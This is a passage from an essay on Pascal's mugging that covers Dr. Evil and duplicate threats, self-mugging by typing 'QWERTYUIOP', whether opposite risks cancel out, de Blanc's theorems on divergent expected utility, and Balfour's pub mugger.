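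Weatherson also considers a victim with infinitely many duplicates, each with a number. If she gives every number the same probability, that probability has to be zero. The probabilities then add up to zero, but standard probability theory requires them to add up to one, because she is certain to have one of the numbers. He admits that this argument isn't conclusive, and a mugger who makes only finitely many copies avoids this version of it. A philosopher who thinks that evidence depends on a person's real surroundings can object even when there is only one duplicate. On that view, the real Dr. Evil's memories might be evidence that he is Dr. Evil, even though the duplicate's experiences feel the same.

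Elga is uneasy about his own conclusion. Dr. Evil could have protected himself by installing hundreds of brains in vats at his base, all with his experiences, and arranging to torture any that surrendered. He would then be more likely to be one of those brains than the Force's duplicate, so he should refuse to surrender. The Force could respond with thousands of brains and Dr. Evil with millions, and Elga dislikes the idea that the fate of the Earth might depend on such a "brain race".

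An updateless Dr. Evil wouldn't need the brains, because before the message arrived he was sure who he was and didn't care what happened to any duplicates. From that standpoint, the best policy was to ignore threats against them. If he follows that policy, he keeps his base, and the duplicate, who reasons identically, is tortured. Refusing to update makes Nesov's victim pay for a prize she has already lost, but it lets Dr. Evil ignore a threat that, for all he can now tell, is aimed at him.

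## The same problem without a mugger

Every case so far has included someone who makes a demand, an offer or a prediction. But a person can think of 3^^^^3 deaths unprompted, and an expected utility maximiser who does so may have to take them into account.

### Typing QWERTYUIOP

Tom McCabe, an early commenter on *Pascal's Mugging*, wrote that typing "QWERTYUIOP" might cause a near-infinity of death and suffering if our world is a simulation and its overlords have programmed it oddly. He types it anyway, because typing it could just as easily save lives. Another commenter, Mitchell Porter, said that you can "pascal-mug yourself" by wondering whether 3^^^^3 people will be created and destroyed depending on whether you do something.

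Refusing to type isn't obviously safer, because doing nothing might also kill 3^^^^3 people. One commenter worried that a mind that took the danger seriously would never type the string again, and would then give up every other action for the same reason. Another asked why an AI that would pay the mugger should wait for one to turn up, when it could send everybody five dollars with a note asking them not to kill a huge number of people.

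### Does every threat have an opposite?

McCabe justifies typing by arguing that the chances of doom and rescue cancel out. The mugger's victim can try the same reply. For every being who punishes people for refusing to pay, he can imagine another who punishes them for paying. This second being resembles the No-mega, who rewards people for refusing Omega.

One commenter argues for exact cancellation by sketching two programs. In one, the universe deletes 3^^^^3 people if an AI saves a drowning child, and otherwise carries on as normal. The other swaps the two outcomes. The programs are equally long, so the Solomonoff prior shouldn't favour either, and we could also add to one anything we add to the other.

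Yudkowsky replied to McCabe that doom and rescue are different scenarios, and asked what would happen if an AI calculated their probabilities without wanting them to come out equal. If they differed by only 2 to the power of minus a googolplex, multiplying that difference by 3^^^^3 would still give roughly 3^^^^3. The problem remains even if the difference favours refusing, because the AI would still ignore everything else and act on that difference.

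The two programs are the same length because each states its rule explicitly, but a simulation could also kill people by accident. A badly written one might crash when somebody types a certain string, even with no instruction to do so, whereas one that crashes *unless* somebody types that string probably needs an extra instruction. If so, typing the string is slightly more likely to cause a disaster than to prevent one, and with 3^^^^3 lives at stake, that difference is enough to decide against typing it.

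McCabe asked how a calculation could favour either outcome when the AI has no data about them. But the AI has priors before it gets any data, and a lack of data doesn't make them equal. One commenter thinks that humans aren't smart enough to calculate such probabilities and can reasonably treat them as cancelling, whereas a superintelligent AI would have no reason to round them off. Another expects the AI to get stuck considering every equally complex hypothesis and to have made no visible progress by the time the last proton decays, so it would neither give the mugger five dollars nor do anything else.

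We might instead assume that only the possibilities we haven't thought of cancel out. A commenter imagines a button with a 45% chance of paying $10, a 45% chance of costing $5 and a 10% chance of doing something unknown. If the unknown effects cancel out, pressing it is worth $2.25 on average. But suppose we learn that one of those effects is a 10^−100 chance of killing 3^^^^3 people. We now have a specific reason not to press the button, and no equally specific reason to press it. The commenter had hoped to justify ignoring chances that small, but decided that the argument failed.

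### What the mugger's words add

When there is a mugger, the victim has slightly more evidence. One commenter accepts that typing QWERTYUIOP is safe, because there is no evidence either way, but says that a threat is slight evidence and enough to decide the matter. Another reader asks why an imaginary counter-mugger doesn't cancel out the real one, and someone answers that the victim has actually met the real one.

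A threat could also be evidence that the speaker will do the opposite. One commenter observes that if someone is known for sarcasm, his saying that he will do something makes it less likely that he will. We have no idea what sort of mind a being from outside the Matrix has, so the commenter concludes that its claims shouldn't affect our expectations at all. But the victim needs to know that the evidence is perfectly balanced, and being unsure which way it points doesn't establish that.

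The typist may also have some evidence. One reader suggests that whoever runs the simulation might have put the idea about QWERTYUIOP into his mind. If that is even slightly more likely when the letters matter, having the idea is very weak evidence that they do.

Even so, this reasoning doesn't clearly favour the mugger. The victim could spend the five dollars on a sandwich instead, and one commenter imagines the sandwich maker giving the money to a Simulated People Protection Fund. Another asks whether a dollar already has infinite expected value, given all the weird, improbable things it might do. If the sandwich has some minute chance of saving 3^^^^^3 people, the mugger's 3^^^^3 hardly matters. The mugger mentions only one enormous number, but a victim who consistently multiplied probabilities by stakes would also have to consider all the larger ones.

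The commenter who announced an "anti-mugging" against anyone who gives in is a real example of the counter-mugger that the victim had only imagined. Suppose the victim has credence a that the mugger will cause harm N if he refuses, and credence b that the anti-mugger will cause harm M if he pays. Ignoring the five dollars, he should refuse if b × M is greater than a × N. If the anti-mugger's general announcement is a million times less credible than the mugger's personal threat, M must be more than a million times N for this to hold.

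When a critic raised this, the anti-mugger replied that the harm was too big to write down on all the world's paper, even in a notation that can express far larger numbers than up-arrows can. If a and b don't shrink as the numbers grow, this reply is enough to make the victim refuse. But the mugger can name an even larger number, and the victim will obey him until the anti-mugger answers.

### Adding up the possibilities

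Even if every possible disaster were matched by an equally probable rescue of the same size, the disasters and rescues might not cancel out. Suppose typing QWERTYUIOP has a 1/4 chance of saving 4 lives and the same chance of costing 4, a 1/8 chance of saving 16 and the same chance of costing 16, a 1/16 chance of saving 64 and the same chance of costing 64, and so on. These probabilities add up to 1. Multiplying each by its number of lives gives +1, −1, +2, −2, +4, −4 and so on, and the total depends on how we add them.

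| How we add the terms | Running total | Result |
|---|---|---|
| (1 − 1) + (2 − 2) + (4 − 4) + ... | 0, 0, 0, ... | Zero |
| 1 − 1 + 2 − 2 + 4 − 4 + ... | 1, 0, 2, 0, 4, 0, ... | Never settles |
| 1 + 2 − 1 + 4 − 2 + 8 − 4 + ... | 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 12, 8, ... | Rises without limit |
| −1 − 2 + 1 − 4 + 2 − 8 + 4 − ... | −1, −3, −2, −6, −4, −12, −8, ... | Falls without limit |

All four rows use the same possibilities with the same probabilities. A commenter on *Pascal's Mugging* makes this point with 3^^^3, 3^^^^3 and so on, and asks what order we should count expected utility in. If we were adding up the good and bad events in an endless history, we could at least start with the earliest, but possibilities have no such order. The total in the cancellation reply is zero because each disaster is paired with its opposite before anything is added up.

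The order of the terms can change a series' sum even when the terms shrink toward zero. The series 1 − 1 + 1/2 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/3 + ... approaches zero. If we take two gains for every loss, as in 1 + 1/2 − 1 + 1/3 + 1/4 − 1/2 + ..., it approaches about 0.69, and other orders can give any total we choose.

De Blanc's 2007 theorem shows that an agent with a prior like Solomonoff's faces the worse kind of series, in which infinitely many terms have a size of at least 1, so the running total doesn't settle on a number in any order. The agent's probabilities and utilities don't have to be computable. The theorem requires only a positive, computable lower limit for the probability of each computable hypothesis that fits the evidence, and a utility whose absolute value is always at least that of some computable function with no upper limit. An agent that recognises unlimited harms but no unlimited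 benefits can therefore meet these conditions.

The enormous utilities in the proof come from the outputs of computer programs. De Blanc numbers all programs and defines B(j) as the largest output that any of the first j produces before it halts. For each program that halts, he builds a hypothesis that agrees with everything the agent has seen, but in which the act the agent is considering leads to a utility with an absolute value at least as large as the program's output. Each hypothesis's probability has a computable lower limit, so 1 divided by the smallest of the first j limits is a computable function of j. Like the busy beaver numbers, B(j) outgrows any computable function, so it exceeds this one for infinitely many j. Each time it does, the absolute value of one hypothesis's utility, multiplied by that hypothesis's probability, is at least 1.

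If the agent compares two untried acts by the differences between their outcomes, the series of differences doesn't converge either. The agent must consider hypotheses in which one act has an ordinary result and the other an enormous one, and de Blanc's construction works for those too.

Experience doesn't solve the problem, as de Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, shows for an agent that keeps acting and observing. The troublesome hypotheses predict everything the agent has seen so far, so by Bayes' rule its observations can't make them less probable. If there is no upper limit to how good its perceptions can be, every policy has an expected utility that is either infinite or undefined. If there is also no lower limit, every policy's expected utility is undefined. (In both cases, the agent must be able to find arbitrarily extreme outcomes by computation.)

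The 2009 theorem assumes that the agent cares only about its own perceptions. De Blanc compares this to caring about your perception of your family rather than about your family. The theorem therefore applies more naturally to Bostrom's Pascal, who wants happy days for himself, than to someone worried about 3^^^^3 strangers he will never see. De Blanc thinks a similar argument may work for other kinds of utility function, but doesn't prove it.

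De Blanc calls a limit on utility perhaps the simplest remedy. He also suggests considering fewer hypotheses or using a utility function that no program can compute. In his example of such a function, the value of a series of perceptions is the length of the shortest program that produces it. A commenter on *Pascal's Mugging* had similarly proposed that utility should grow no faster than the length of a scenario's description. Another commenter thought our intuitions might already work this way, since killing 3^^^^^3 puppies doesn't feel much worse than killing 3^^^^3. Yudkowsky awarded that commenter a mock prize for "Scope Insensitivity". Tying utility to description length would help the typist as well as the mugger's victim, but only if both accept that an easily described massacre of 3^^^^3 people isn't much worse than a far smaller one.

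### A pint for the future of humanity

Balfour, in *Pascal’s Mugger Strikes Again*, describes a mugging without magic or up-arrows. A stranger in a present-day pub asks a descendant of Blaise Pascal to buy him a pint. This Pascal also maximises expected utility, puts no limit on it, and cares about everyone equally, including people in the distant future.

The mugger hands Pascal academic papers suggesting that Earth could support human life for another billion years. With a billion people alive at a time, about ten quadrillion (10^16) people could still be born. The mugger then claims that a secret organisation is about to release a plague that will wipe out humanity. The brewery that makes Pascal's beer also develops vaccines, and only it is close to having one for this plague. It needs another £2 for its electricity bill, and this is the only pub that sells its beer.

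Pascal gives the plague a probability of one in a billion and, if it is real, gives the pint a one-in-a-million chance of making the difference. That gives him a 10^−15 chance of saving 10^16 lives, or ten lives on average. He then objects that there is a 99% chance humanity will die out early anyway. The mugger divides by a hundred, which leaves a tenth of a life. A life lasts about 20,000 days, so the pint is worth 2,000 days of life, and Pascal buys it. Balfour's mugger says 200 days, apparently by mistake.

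This mugger can't keep raising his number, because he took it from published estimates of how long Earth will stay habitable. Pascal could therefore have kept his money by doubting the brewery story more. If he had given it a one-in-a-trillion chance, the pint would have been worth about three expected minutes of life. The probability he chose may well have been too high, since a stranger who wants a drink has an obvious reason to invent such a story. An ordinary amount of extra doubt would be enough here, though it would not offset 3^^^^3 lives.

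After getting his pint, the mugger warns Pascal that the future of humanity will now mug him every waking moment. Suppose Pascal is choosing between two shops, and the road to one passes an important diplomatic building. On that road, he is slightly more likely to crash into an envoy about to secure a treaty that would make nuclear war less likely. The mugger says Pascal should therefore drive to the other shop.

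Pascal replies with a story of his own. The shop near the diplomats has calming blue packaging, and the other shop's is a fierce orange. If he helps the blue shop stay in business, some future leader is more likely to shop there, feel calmer and avoid a rash decision. He suggests that such risks balance out, or that he might as well assume they do, since nobody could work out the difference. The mugger answers that having a story for each side doesn't make the stories equally plausible, and that even the smallest difference in probability is enough to decide between the shops.

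On Pascal's figures, preventing extinction saves about 10^14 lives on average, after allowing for the 99% chance that humanity dies out early anyway. Ten minutes is about 3.5 × 10^−7 of a life. If one shop is ten minutes closer, Pascal should still drive to the farther one if that lowers the risk of extinction by more than about 3.5 × 10^−21. The ten minutes can therefore decide his choice only if the extinction risks of the two trips match to about twenty decimal places. With 3^^^^3 lives at stake, they would have to match exactly.

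Pascal could deny that he has such precise probabilities. Weatherson would let Dr. Evil use a range of probabilities instead of a single number, and Pascal could likewise say that the difference in risk lies somewhere between slightly below zero and slightly above it. He then couldn't use expected utility to decide which shop is better, so he would need some other reason to ignore the envoy and go to the nearer one.

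### Nobody to refuse

A policy of refusal protects the shopkeeper because the window-breaker predicts the refusal and stays away. It can't protect the typist, or Pascal on his way to the shops, because the keyboard and the envoy don't respond to predictions of what the typist or Pascal will do. Causal, evidential and functional decision theory agree about these cases, as long as nobody has acted on a prediction. Keeping credences secret also gives no protection when nobody is trying to exploit them.

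One commenter on *Pascal's Mugging* suggested that an agent might disregard any consequence that depends on the choices of an adversary it has labelled unreasonable. The commenter saw that this wouldn't help someone with no adversary to label, such as a man who has calculated that wiping his nose is very slightly more likely to kill 3^^^^3 people in a parallel universe than to save them.

Doubts about the mugger's motives also mostly don't apply here. A victim can ask why such a powerful being would want five dollars, or whether it is testing him, but the typist's simulation might crash without anyone intending it. The typist can still suspect that he imagined the danger for no good reason. That suspicion lowers his credence, but not in proportion to the number he imagines.

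Balfour's pub is an intermediate case, because the stranger does want a drink. A policy of never buying drinks for strangers with such stories would discourage frauds who could predict it. But if the story is true, the stranger is making an offer rather than a threat, and refusing him would not prevent the plague, which is coming whether or not he asks for a pint.

Replies that don't depend on the mugger's strategy still apply. Pascal could put a limit on utility or ignore chances as small as 10^−15, with the same drawbacks as when Omega makes the offer. The leverage penalty would reduce the typist's credence that he alone decides the fate of 3^^^^3 people, but it wouldn't require Pascal in the pub to lower his credence in the mugger's story. For 10^16 people, Yudkowsky's cap of 100/N is 10^−14, ten times the probability Pascal had already given that story.
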